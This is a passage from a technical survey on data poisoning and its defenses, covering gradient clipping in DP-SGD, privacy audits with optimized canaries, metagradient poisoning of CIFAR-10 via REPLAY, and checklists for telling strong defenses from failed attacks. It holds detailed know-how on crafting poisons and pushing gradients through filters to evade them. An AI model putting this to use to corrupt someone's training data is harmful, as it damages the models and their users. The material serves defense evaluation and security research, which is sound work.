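Neither Geiping and colleagues nor Borgnia and colleagues report an $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ for their noisy models. Clipping whole batches makes any guarantee very weak. Suppose a victim averages 128 gradients and adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each coordinate. If the victim first clips every gradient to length 1, adding or removing one example changes the average by at most 1/128, so the noise is 6.4 times as large as the change. If the victim clips only the average to length 1, one extreme example could in principle reverse it,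 which is a change of 2. The noise is then only one fortieth of the change, and the provable $\varepsilon$ is in the hundreds after a single step.

Batch clipping is also a weaker defense against poisoning than per-example clipping. Suppose a batch has nine clean examples with gradient $(1,0)$ and one poison with gradient $(0,40)$. Their sum is $(9,40)$, which has length 41. Clipping the sum to length 1 gives $(0.22,\,0.98)$, so the update still points almost entirely in the poison's direction. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before adding them gives $(9,1)$, so the poison has little influence.

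The order matters even more in federated learning, where participants train a shared model and can submit gradients directly. If the server clips only the sum, a single malicious participant can submit a gradient that cancels everyone else's and replaces the sum with any vector up to the clipping norm. If the server clips each submission first, $M$ malicious participants can add any vector of length up to $Mc$ to the sum. The same limit applies to $M$ poisoned training images, but images can't produce arbitrary gradients, so an attacker who can only change images will usually do less damage than the limit allows.

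The success rates for batch-clipped training therefore apply only to training with noise and a cap on each update, and don't measure how well DP-SGD with a meaningful privacy guarantee resists poisoning.

### Clipping against one poison and against many

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested clipping and noise separately. They observed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. Clipping should reduce the difference in length, and noise should keep several poisons from moving the model in the same direction. They used DP-SGD for both but didn't calculate a privacy guarantee, and found it could help against poisoning even with settings too weak to provide meaningful privacy.

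Clipping worked well against a single poisoned image or record. The attack altered one example so that the model represented it internally much like the target, then added it to the victim's data for further training. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets for a logistic regression model of customer purchases. Clipping at 0.1 reduced this to 9.3%, with a relative accuracy loss of less than 10%. In one case with clipping at 4.0 and some noise, the length of the average poison gradient fell from 7.5 to 1.1 times that of the clean gradient.

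The defense reduced accuracy much more for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Clipping at 0.1 lowered the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its original accuracy. A setting that included noise gave about the same success rate, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

Using more poisons overcame the clipping. On the purchase data, the attack with several poisons succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping norm Hong and colleagues tried. Lowering the norm from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, which is still very few for most attackers. This fits the limit of $Mc$, since five aligned poisons can make up for the victim shortening each gradient to a fifth of its length.

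Noise lowered the attack's success rate but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With clipping at 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack on logistic regression succeeded 7.1% of the time and needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. Every attack failed against a neural network with a noise multiplier of 1.0, but that model lost 61% of its accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. For a logistic regression model that told dresses from coats, they added flipped-label poisons equal to 40% of the clean data. Clipping at 4.0 reduced the relative accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise did not reduce it further. However, against the 2017 attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping at 2.0 raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

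That attack put all 4,320 poisons at three points. According to Hong and colleagues, the linear model first fit its boundary to these points and then adjusted only slightly to the clean data. Its final training accuracy was over 90% on the poisons and under 80% on the clean examples. They called such poisons unrealistic, and a human might well notice thousands of copies. But copying points is also the simplest way to get aligned gradients, and the gradients stay aligned after each one is clipped.

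None of these attacks optimized poisons through clipping or noise. The figure of 5.4 poisons therefore applies to an attacker who simply adds more of the usual poison. An attacker who chose poisons for the direction of their clipped gradients might need fewer. The single-poison results might also understate what such an attacker could do, although clipping limits the poison's gradient to length $c$ per step however well the attacker optimizes.

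### Optimizing audit examples and transferring them to DP-SGD

Privacy auditors also choose training examples for their effect on a model trained with DP-SGD. An audit checks the guarantee from below: the mathematics proves that $\varepsilon$ is at most some value, and the audit tries to show that it is at least some other value. The auditor prepares special examples, called *canaries*, adds a random half of them to the training data, and guesses from the finished model which ones the victim trained on. If $\delta=0$, a model with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ lets the auditor guess a canary's status correctly with probability at most

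$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon=8$. A high rate of correct guesses therefore rules out a small $\varepsilon$.

Boglioni and colleagues used metagradients to make canaries easier to recognize. They repeated these steps 500 times:

1. Split 1,000 canaries at random into an included half and an excluded half.
2. Train a small ResNet-9 on the ordinary images and the included canaries, without clipping or noise.
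3. Subtract the model's total loss on the excluded canaries from its total loss on the included ones.
4. Differentiate this difference through the entire training run with respect to the canaries' pixels, and change the pixels to lower it.

They then put the finished canaries into the training data of a larger network trained with DP-SGD. They used ordinary training only to optimize the canaries, as an easier surrogate for the whole private training procedure. Optimizing one set took 96 to 120 hours on an A100 graphics card, but the auditor can reuse the set for other models and privacy levels.

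The table gives the measured lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch with $\delta=10^{-5}$, averaged over five runs. Higher values mean a stronger audit.

| Canaries | Proven limit $\varepsilon=8$ | Proven limit $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized with metagradients | 0.732 | 0.000 |
| Random training images | 0.405 | 0.030 |
| Random images with wrong labels | 0.225 | 0.000 |
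| ClipBKD | 0.270 | 0.165 |
| Longest gradient | 0.970 | 0.263 |

At a proven limit of 8, the optimized canaries gave a much higher bound than random images, so a gradient computed through ordinary training can transfer to DP-SGD. But a reviewer of the paper suggested a simpler method that did better, which was to optimize each image to have the largest possible gradient norm on an ordinarily trained surrogate. This method doesn't require differentiating through training.

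The clipping derivative suggests a possible reason. An image with a gradient longer than $c$ contributes the full length $c$ whenever it appears in a batch, while an ordinary image that the model has already learned may contribute much less. The metagradient canaries came from training without clipping, where extra length always increases an image's influence. Clipping their gradients during the victim's training may have removed some of what made them effective. Boglioni and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

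ClipBKD, a 2020 method, also accounts for clipping. It uses a singular value decomposition of the data to build a canary that keeps its effect after clipping. Its inventors designed it for one canary and many training runs. Boglioni and colleagues needed 1,000 canaries for a single run, so they used 1,000 principal components. At a limit of 8, the results were worse than with random images, but this is weak evidence of how well the original method works with one canary.

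The ranking also depends on the data and the model. On MNIST, the metagradient canaries scored 0.669 at a limit of 8, compared with 0.485 for the longest-gradient images and 0.016 for random ones. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the metagradient canaries again scored higher than the longest-gradient images, 0.712 to 0.502. When the victim used DP-SGD only to fine-tune a pretrained network, the longest-gradient images scored higher on CIFAR-10, 1.793 to 1.207.

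The figures at a limit of 1 are too small to rank the methods. The audit reports the highest bound it finds across many numbers of guesses, which pushes every result upward. The tables for the main network give no standard errors, so 0.263 might partly reflect this selection. More noise also makes every canary harder to recognize, however well the auditor has optimized it.

An audit and a poisoning attack use the same derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the training images, but they measure different things at the end of training. A poisoner wants the model to give a wrong answer on a separate target image, so the poison's effect has to spread beyond the poisoned images. An auditor wants the model to have a low loss on each canary it trained on and a high loss on the canaries left out of training. Training on a good canary should therefore change the model's behavior on other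 images as little as possible. The auditor can also use images that look like random shapes, while a targeted poisoner usually has to keep each image close to its original.

For this reason, the transfer to DP-SGD doesn't show that poisons optimized through ordinary training would transfer equally well. But both kinds of test are hard to interpret when the measured bound is low. A bound of 0.970 against a proven limit of 8 could mean that the finished model leaks much less than the proof allows, or that better canaries would detect more leakage. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor could put clipping and noise into the simulated run, use the exact matrix $D$ on the backward pass, and average over noise draws.

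## Differentiating an entire training run

Many of the attacks described so far replace or leave out part of the derivative of training. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can compute that derivative exactly, even for runs with thousands of steps. But attackers still need approximations. The exact gradient of ordinary training is often useless for optimization, so Engstrom and colleagues had to differentiate a modified training procedure. And if the victim's defense contains a rounding step or a hard filter, the exact derivative of that operation is zero almost everywhere.

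### Working backward from the final model

The metagradient is the unrolled gradient from the first section, taken over every step of training. Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's state before step $t$, which contains the model's parameters and anything else the optimizer carries forward, such as momentum. Each update is now $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,\Delta)$. If $a_t$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $s_t$, the attacker can compute it from $a_{t+1}$, starting at the end of training and working backward:

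$$a_T=\nabla_s L_{\text{adv}}(s_T),\qquad a_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top}a_{t+1},\qquad \nabla_\Delta L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\Delta}\Big)^{\!\top}a_{t+1}.$$

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward a poisoned value $x$ in each of two steps. If the attacker's loss is the final parameter, then its derivative with respect to the parameter is $a_2=1$ after the second step and $a_1=0.5$ after the first. The second step contributes $0.5\times1$ to the gradient and the first contributes $0.5\times0.5$, for a total of 0.75. This is correct because the parameter ends at $0.75x$.

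Ordinary automatic differentiation of the whole run would store the intermediate result of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small model trained on handwritten digits. Differentiating one step at a time requires only the optimizer state at each step, but the attacker needs these states in reverse order, and saving all of them takes too much space for a large model.

### Recomputing states instead of storing them

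REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. Suppose a run has nine states, $s_0$ to $s_8$. The attacker trains once and saves $s_0$, $s_3$ and $s_6$. They restart from $s_6$, recompute $s_7$ and $s_8$, and work backward through those steps. They then delete the recomputed states, restart from $s_3$ and do the same for the previous segment. In a longer run, REPLAY divides each segment into smaller segments in the same way.

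If REPLAY divides each segment into $k$ parts, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states at a time and repeats about $\log_k T$ training runs' worth of steps. For a run of $T = 1{,}024$ steps, $k=2$ requires 20 stored states and ten extra runs, $k=4$ requires the same storage but only five extra runs, and $k=32$ requires 64 stored states and two extra runs.

The backward pass adds to this, because each training step already contains a gradient, which the attacker has to differentiate again. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and can't use the specialized software that speeds up normal training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) put the total computation for one CIFAR-10 metagradient at three to five times that of training the model once. *Data Attribution via Sketched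 Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation as comparable to that of training. At the CIFAR-10 figure, an attack with 500 updates would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

The recomputed states are correct only if training repeats exactly, so for each metagradient the attacker has to fix the batch order, the random augmentation and every other random choice. A defense gives them more to reproduce. For example, they would have to regenerate DP-SGD's noise from the same seed, or include in the state the list of examples that a filter such as EPIC dropped.

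Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing states by running the updates in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues chose not to do this because many common optimizers, including plain stochastic gradient descent, aren't reversible in general, and reversing updates causes numerical precision problems.

### Why an exact gradient can be useless

Repeated multiplication is one reason the metagradients of standard training can be infinite. If each step stretched a small displacement of the parameters by 5%, the displacement would grow by a factor of about $5\times10^{40}$ over 1,920 steps. This exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the computer would record infinity.

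Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can produce an infinite derivative in a single step. It divides each update by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is infinite at $v=0$. Engstrom and colleagues added a small constant inside the square root. With a constant of $10^{-7}$, the derivative can't exceed about 1,600.

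A finite gradient can also be useless if it changes too quickly. Suppose an attacker wants to lower

$$f(z)=z+0.01\sin(1000z).$$

This function rises by about 1 when $z$ increases by 1, so the attacker should lower $z$. But its exact slope is $1+10\cos(1000z)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at 47% of points. An attacker who follows it with very small steps will stop in the nearest dip. Averaging the slopes at random nearby points would give the overall slope of 1, but the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 200 draws, each requiring another metagradient.

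In optimization theory, a function is *smooth* if its gradient changes slowly. If moving a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta d$, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lowers the function by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2\beta)$. In the example, $\beta$ is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only tiny steps.

### Measuring metasmoothness with three training runs

Engstrom and colleagues use the word *metasmooth* for a training procedure whose result responds smoothly to changes in its inputs. To measure this, they choose a random direction $v$ in which to change the training images and a small distance $h$. They then train three models from the same random seed: one on the original images, one on images moved by $hv$, and one on images moved by $2hv$. If the final parameters are $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$, the score is

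$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_j d_j\;\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{h,j}-\theta_{0,j})\;\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{h,j})}{\sum_j d_j},\qquad d_j=|\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{0,j}|.$$

Each parameter counts as $+1$ if it moved the same way both times and $-1$ if it reversed. The weight $d_j$ is its total change from the first run to the third. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and it would average about 0 if the three runs ended at unrelated parameters.

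| Parameter | Original | Moved by $hv$ | Moved by $2hv$ | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

These three parameters give a score of $(2-1)/3=0.33$. Parameter C is the least smooth, but it has no effect on the score because it returned to where it started. The score can therefore miss some rough behavior, but it requires no metagradient, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it.

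Engstrom and colleagues measured the score for many versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, perturbing 1,000 training images each time. Standard versions were not metasmooth. Placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values across each batch, before the activation functions instead of after them raised the score. Widening the network and scaling down its final outputs also raised it. For the poisoning test, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighboring values, so its derivative jumps when a different value becomes the largest. The derivative of an average is constant.

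The most metasmooth versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. The score is measured in only one direction at one starting point, but it strongly predicted how far the attacker could raise validation loss by following metagradients.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that a simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only the rest of the run. A poisoner who did this would ignore the poison's effect on early training.

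### Poisoning CIFAR-10 with metagradients

For the poisoning test, Engstrom and colleagues used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy and could alter 1,000 training images, or 2.5%. The altered images had to have valid pixel values but didn't have to resemble the originals, and the attacker could also change their labels. Starting from the original images, the attack repeats these steps:

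1. Train a metasmooth ResNet-9 from new random parameters, in a new batch order, on data that includes the current poisons.
2. Use REPLAY to differentiate the loss on a random batch of validation images with respect to the poisons.
3. Change each value in the poisons by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this loss, and bring any invalid value back into range.

Each metagradient is exact for one seed, but the seed changes at every step, so over many steps the attack averages over seeds, much like EOT with one draw per step. This addresses the overfitting to a single run that MetaPoison warned about.

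The attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The paper's text describes a training run of 12 passes through the data, but its table of settings lists 18.

### The comparison with Gradient Canceling

Engstrom and colleagues compared their attack with Gradient Canceling. Lu, Kamath and Yu developed that method from the decoy-parameter method of Koh and colleagues in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The attacker creates the decoy by damaging a trained model's parameters directly, then looks for poisons that bring the total training gradient at the decoy as close to zero as possible. The attacker computes gradients only at this fixed model, which avoids a long product of derivatives that could overflow. But even if the total gradient is zero at the decoy,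 a victim who starts training from random parameters may never reach it.

The poison budget may also be too small for the total to reach zero. Lu and colleagues derived a minimum amount of poison for each set of damaged parameters. For their CIFAR-10 target, the proven minimum is roughly a third the size of the clean dataset. A less conservative estimate, which they found more accurate in practice, is 129% of the clean dataset's size. With only 3% poison, the attack can't reach the target, but it still lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points.

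When Engstrom and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a footnote, they attribute the difference to their requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. Lu and colleagues' results on MNIST support part of this explanation. With 3% poison, clipping the images to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss from 9.6 to 5.9 points for a convolutional network and from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression.

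Clipping roughly halved the damage in those tests, whereas the CIFAR-10 figure fell by a factor of more than 13. Other differences may have contributed. The two papers used different networks, and Lu and colleagues added poisons to the clean data instead of replacing part of it, although replacement was slightly more damaging in their MNIST test. They also optimized only the images, while the metagradient attack changed labels too. The gap between 14 points and less than one therefore doesn't measure only the benefit of exact gradients, and a Gradient Canceling attack tuned for valid images might have done better.

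### The smoothed learner as a surrogate

An attacker can't choose the victim's pooling layers, so the attacker uses the metasmooth network as a surrogate for the victim's entire training algorithm, in both the forward and the backward pass. The attack can fail because the surrogate's gradient is poor, or because a poison that works on the surrogate doesn't work on the victim.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the quality of the gradient without involving transfer. They gave every training example a weight of 1 and computed the metagradient of a test image's loss with respect to these weights. Subtracting the entries for a group of examples then predicts the loss after removing that group:

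$$L(\text{without group }R)\approx L(\text{all data})-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

They removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained with the same initial parameters and batch order, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96, versus about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a Gemma-2B language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) similarly resumes its retraining checks from a stored optimizer state in the same data order.

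The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the loss isn't linear over large changes. The high correlation is good evidence that metagradients of smooth training are accurate for small changes and a known seed. A poisoner makes larger changes and doesn't know the seed, so they have to recompute the metagradient as the poisons change and average it over seeds.

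To test whether the attack transfers, Engstrom and colleagues put the finished poisons into the training data of a standard, non-smoothed learner. Its accuracy fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop for the smoothed learner.

The rest of the gap could exist because the standard learner is harder to poison, or because the poisons rely on peculiarities of the smoothed one. Computing a more accurate metagradient for the smoothed learner wouldn't show which explanation is right. Poisons made with a surrogate closer to the standard learner might transfer better, but the gradient might be worse. An attacker could also train the standard learner on poisons saved at several stages of the attack and keep the most damaging set, which requires no gradient through the standard learner.

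### Relaxing the number of copies

A dataset also involves discrete choices, such as whether to include an example and how many times to repeat it. Engstrom and colleagues developed a relaxation for these choices in order to select good training data, but an attacker could use it as well. Let $c_i$ be the number of copies of example $i$. They train on the real copies, and at one chosen step $t^*$ they add a weighted sum over all the examples to the loss:

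$$\ell'_t(\theta)=\sum_{x\in B_t}\ell(x;\theta)+\mathbf 1[t=t^*]\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,\ell(x_i;\theta).$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. They compute the metagradient with respect to the weights $z_i$ at $z=0$, where the added sum is zero and training is unchanged. If the derivative for $z_i$ is negative, slightly increasing the weight of example $i$ would lower the loss, so they add a copy of it. If the derivative is positive, they remove a copy, unless there are none left. Each time, they update the counts for only a random part of the dataset.

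Because all the weights are zero, the simulated run never contains fractional examples. This avoids the mismatch of the relaxed filter, which could give a discarded image a weight of 0.48. However, the derivative introduces an error because it uses the effect of a tiny extra weight at one step to estimate the effect of a whole copy throughout training. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the weights were added at step 2,800 of 3,125, so an example that matters mostly at the start of training could get a misleading derivative.

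The method still helped select training data. Gemma-2B scored 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, when trained on the selected data, compared with 35.2% when trained on all the data. The method also overfitted, which is unsurprising because it adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on only a few dozen target examples.

### Putting a defense inside the run

The CIFAR-10 poisoning test included no defense. The victim used random flips and shifts of up to two pixels, but no filter, purifier, gradient clipping or added noise. Since the poisons didn't have to resemble normal images, a filter might have removed many of them.

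Lu and colleagues tested defenses only after creating their poisons. One was Sever, which discards examples whose gradients stand out along the direction of greatest variation. It reduced the accuracy loss for the MNIST convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.6 points with unclipped poisons and from 5.9 to 4.4 with clipped ones. These figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about Sever.

Mujkanovic and colleagues differentiated through the training of defended graph networks in 2022, but two of the closest examples from 2025 and 2026 leave the defense out of the run they differentiate. Boglioni and colleagues optimized their canaries through ordinary training and then transferred them to DP-SGD. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, the attacker simulates an undefended regression model and adds a second objective that penalizes poisons likely to be detected.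 Some defenses left the model worse off against these poisons than no defense at all. Others may also have published attacks that differentiate through a defense.

An attacker could include a hard filter in the gradient calculation by combining REPLAY with a substitute derivative. The poison's effect through the filter is the product of two factors: how the example's weight in training affects the attacker's loss, and how the image's pixels affect that weight. REPLAY can compute the first factor exactly even for an example that the filter drops, as it can for one with zero copies. The second factor is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would replace it with the slope of a sigmoid.

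Suppose a dropped poison would lower the attacker's loss by 0.5 per unit of weight, and its anomaly score is 1 above the threshold. At temperature 1, the sigmoid weight falls by 0.20 per unit of score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then $(-0.5)\times(-0.20)=0.10$, so lowering the score would lower the loss.

The defended run would also have to be metasmooth. If a small change to one image makes the filter drop a different set of examples, the final parameters can jump, and even an accurate derivative on one side of the jump won't predict the result on the other. The changes that made an undefended ResNet-9 smooth may not be enough, so the attacker would have to repeat the three-run measurement with the filter in place.

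## Telling a strong defense from a failed attack gradient

An evaluation measures the poisons that one attacker found, but a defense has to withstand the best poisons that exist. Let $R(\Delta)$ be the probability that the poison $\Delta$ succeeds when a new victim trains on it with the real defense. For every permitted poison,

$$R(\Delta)\le\max_{\Delta'\in\mathcal C}R(\Delta').$$

Because this inequality doesn't involve the gradient, a poison that works on real victims shows that the defense is vulnerable, even if the attacker used a badly biased derivative or guessed. If the poison fails, the best permitted poison could still have any success rate from the measured one up to 100%.

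A high success rate is convincing only if the evaluator measured $R$ itself. An attacker who scores poisons on a relaxed filter may count successes that disappear when the real filter discards those images. An attacker also exaggerates success by choosing poisons with the same victim models that supply the final score. Suppose an attacker makes 20 sets of poisons, each with a true success rate of 10%, tests each set on ten victims, and reports the best result. In 77% of such experiments, the reported success rate will be at least 30%. Training new victims on the chosen set, with new seeds, removes this error.

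The attack also has to stay within the limits the defense claims to handle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this rule for test-time attacks, and it applies equally to limits on the number of poisons, their labels and their pixel values.

### Five causes of an understated attack

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: the substitute derivative is consistently wrong | Repeated gradient estimates agree, but following them doesn't lower the real loss | Compare the predicted change in loss with a finite difference |
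| Vanishing signal: a step in the defense flattens the derivative | The gradient is zero or tiny | Measure the gradient's length before and after each step |
| Variance: random choices swamp the gradient | Estimates from different seeds are nearly perpendicular | Average over more draws |
| Frozen statistics: the attacker ignores the poison's effect on the filter | The filter's statistics shift noticeably once the poison is in the data | Refit the statistics during the attack |
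| Surrogate mismatch: the simulated victim differs from the real one | Poisons work on the simulated victim but not on the real one | Repeat the attack with a closer surrogate |

Bias and variance can look alike because both make the loss fall slowly. To separate them, an attacker can compute two gradient estimates with independent draws. If the average gradient has length 1 and the noise in each estimate has length $s$, the cosine between the two estimates is about $1/(1+s^2)$. The cosine between either estimate and the average gradient is about the square root of that value. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.25, each therefore has a cosine of about 0.5 with the average. Using four times as many draws would raise these figures to 0.57 and 0.76. A cosine near 1 rules out variance but not bias, because a wrong derivative shifts both estimates in the same direction.

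Frozen statistics can be hard to notice because every poison may pass the filter but do less damage than it could. Refitting the statistics greatly strengthened the MNIST-1-7 attack by Koh and colleagues.

The attacker's objective can also be a poor proxy for success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many test-time evaluations used inconsistent losses, so an attack could fail even with a perfect optimizer. Gradient matching carries the same risk because it rewards alignment at one set of parameters. An evaluator can check for this problem by saving poisons at several stages of the attack and training victims on each set. If the matching loss keeps improving while the attack's success on those victims stays flat or falls, more optimization won't help, and the attacker needs a different objective.

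### Checking that the attack can work at all

Most published advice on finding these errors concerns test-time attacks, which an evaluator can try on a finished model in seconds or minutes. Examples include the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, the case studies by Tramèr and colleagues, and the automated checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021). The logic also applies to poisoning, but measuring an attack's real success requires training new victim models.

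An attack labeled adaptive still needs checking, as the history of test-time defenses shows. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they circumvented the thirteen defenses they studied using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

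A good control is a defense that leaves the training data unchanged. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking an otherwise undefended model that contains the same non-differentiable components, and trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. For poisoning, the evaluator could round 8-bit images to 256 levels, which leaves every image unchanged but gives a derivative of zero, or run a filter with a threshold so high that it discards nothing. If adding either one weakens the attack, the problem must be in the gradient calculation.

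Pintor and colleagues automated several inexpensive checks and recommend running them in a fixed order:

1. On about ten inputs, look for gradients that are zero or undefined, and for a loss that jumps around under tiny changes to the input.
2. Run the full attack, then check whether it found a successful input along the way but returned a different one.
3. Check whether the loss was still falling when the attack stopped.
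4. Check whether the attack beat a surrogate but not the real defense.
5. If the attack still fails, remove the limit on the size of the changes and try again.

The second check revealed that four widely used software libraries implemented projected gradient descent incorrectly, returning the last input instead of the best one. In one defense's original evaluation, the attack had found and then discarded successful inputs for 23% of the images. The third check revealed a defense whose designers had run only ten attack steps. Its accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

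A poisoning attacker can apply the first three checks to the outer loop. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. Gradient matching is sensitive to the number of steps, as the earlier comparison of 50 and 250 steps showed.

### Comparing attacks and enlarging the budget

The adaptive attack should do at least as well as every attack that ignores the defense, because an informed attacker could use any of them. If it does worse than one of them, the evaluator should report the stronger result and look for a fault in the adaptive attack.

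Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison for each example instead of only comparing averages. If one attack works on targets 1 to 5 out of ten and another on targets 4 to 8, each succeeds on half the targets, but together they cover 80%. A test-time attacker can often try both attacks and keep whichever works. A poisoner may have only one attempt, and would then have to use simulated victims to choose an attack for each target. The evaluator should score those choices on new victims, because picking the winner from the final results would exaggerate success, as in the example with 20 poison sets.

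The attacks also need comparable tuning and compute. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that test-time evaluations still use mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal compute budgets. Similar differences complicate comparing Gradient Canceling with metagradients.

Next, the evaluator can enlarge the attacker's budget. At test time, an attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with one from another class, so Carlini and colleagues expect a success rate of 100%. When Pintor and colleagues removed the limit for six published robust classifiers, their standard attacks still failed on at least two of ten images for every model, so they considered the reported robustness figures unreliable.

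No single poisoning budget guarantees that every attack will succeed. If the poisoned images carry the attacker's chosen label and their pixels can change without limit, the attacker can turn them into copies of the target, and an undefended network that fits its training data will learn the wrong label for the target. But a filter with trusted statistics might discard every copy, however many the attacker adds. The evaluator therefore needs a poison, perhaps made by hand, that they have confirmed works against the particular defense at some large budget. An optimizer with the same budget should find a poison at least as effective.

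Attack success also shouldn't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker who may alter 5% of the images can still alter only 1%. If measured success is lower at 5% by more than chance would explain, the optimizer has failed to find an available poison that works better.

### Testing the gradient directly

Estimating a complete gradient by finite differences would take thousands of training runs, but checking one direction takes only two per seed. The evaluator uses the same seed to train one victim on the current poison and another on the poison after a step along the proposed direction. Ten seeds take 20 runs.

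Suppose the gradient predicts that a step will lower the attacker's loss by 0.10. A measured average decrease of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.02, would support the gradient's accuracy. A decrease of 0.01 with the same standard error would not, although the step might have been too long for a linear prediction. The evaluator can try a shorter step, but if the defense rounds values, the step must still be long enough to cross some rounding thresholds. Gradient matching doesn't predict the change in the attacker's actual loss, so the evaluator can instead compare its step with random steps of the same size. If the matching step lowers the loss no more than the random steps do, the matching direction isn't helping the search.

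For a defense that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness and confirming that the attack then works. A poisoning evaluator can give the attacker the victim's exact initialization, batch order, crops and noise. If the attack still fails, unpredictability can't be the reason. If it succeeds, the evaluator can hide the sources of randomness again one at a time and increase the number of draws until the success rate stops rising. This test would help explain why simulating Geiping and colleagues' poisoning-based adversarial training weakened the attack on it.

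The evaluator should also repeat the attack with different functions on the backward pass and keep the real defense on the forward pass. For a rounding step, these could include the identity and a smooth curve, and for a filter, sigmoids at several temperatures. If success varies widely, the weaker versions understate the attack's strength, and the best one may too. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, because the substitutes may share an error. Where an exact derivative exists, as for gradient clipping, the evaluator should include it.

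### Searching without the gradient

An attack that doesn't use gradients has less information than one that does, so it should usually do worse. When it does better, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the defense is hiding useful gradients. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that their gradient-free search for ReLU networks left similar or significantly lower accuracy than standard gradient attacks.

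These searches don't transfer directly to poisoning, because each query would mean training a victim model. Carlini and colleagues mention test-time attacks that need more than 100,000 queries. At ten minutes of training per query, that search would take almost two years on one machine. A poisoner can instead search over a few choices, such as which images to alter, how strongly to blend the target into them and how many near-copies to use. Four sets of images and five blending strengths give only 20 combinations.

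The comparison should also include simple rules. In the privacy audits, at a proven limit of 8, choosing the images with the longest gradients gave a higher bound than metagradients did. Random noise within the pixel limit is a useful minimum baseline, since optimization hasn't helped if the poison does no better.

Finally, the evaluator can remove parts of the defense one at a time. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time without a defense, 85% with random crops and 80% with crops and clipping, but only 2% after the victim adds a filter. The evaluator should count how many poisons the filter discards. If it discards most of them, the attacker needs a better way to evade it. If most pass but have no effect, the attacker may have weakened them too much to evade the filter, or the filter may have discarded the few that mattered. The evaluator can also loosen the filter's threshold until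 the attack works, then tighten it gradually while reusing the previous poisons, to see where the search starts to fail.

Passing all of these checks makes a defense more credible but doesn't prove that it works. Pintor and colleagues give the same warning about their own checks, which detect only known kinds of failure.

### Was the CutMix reversal more than chance?

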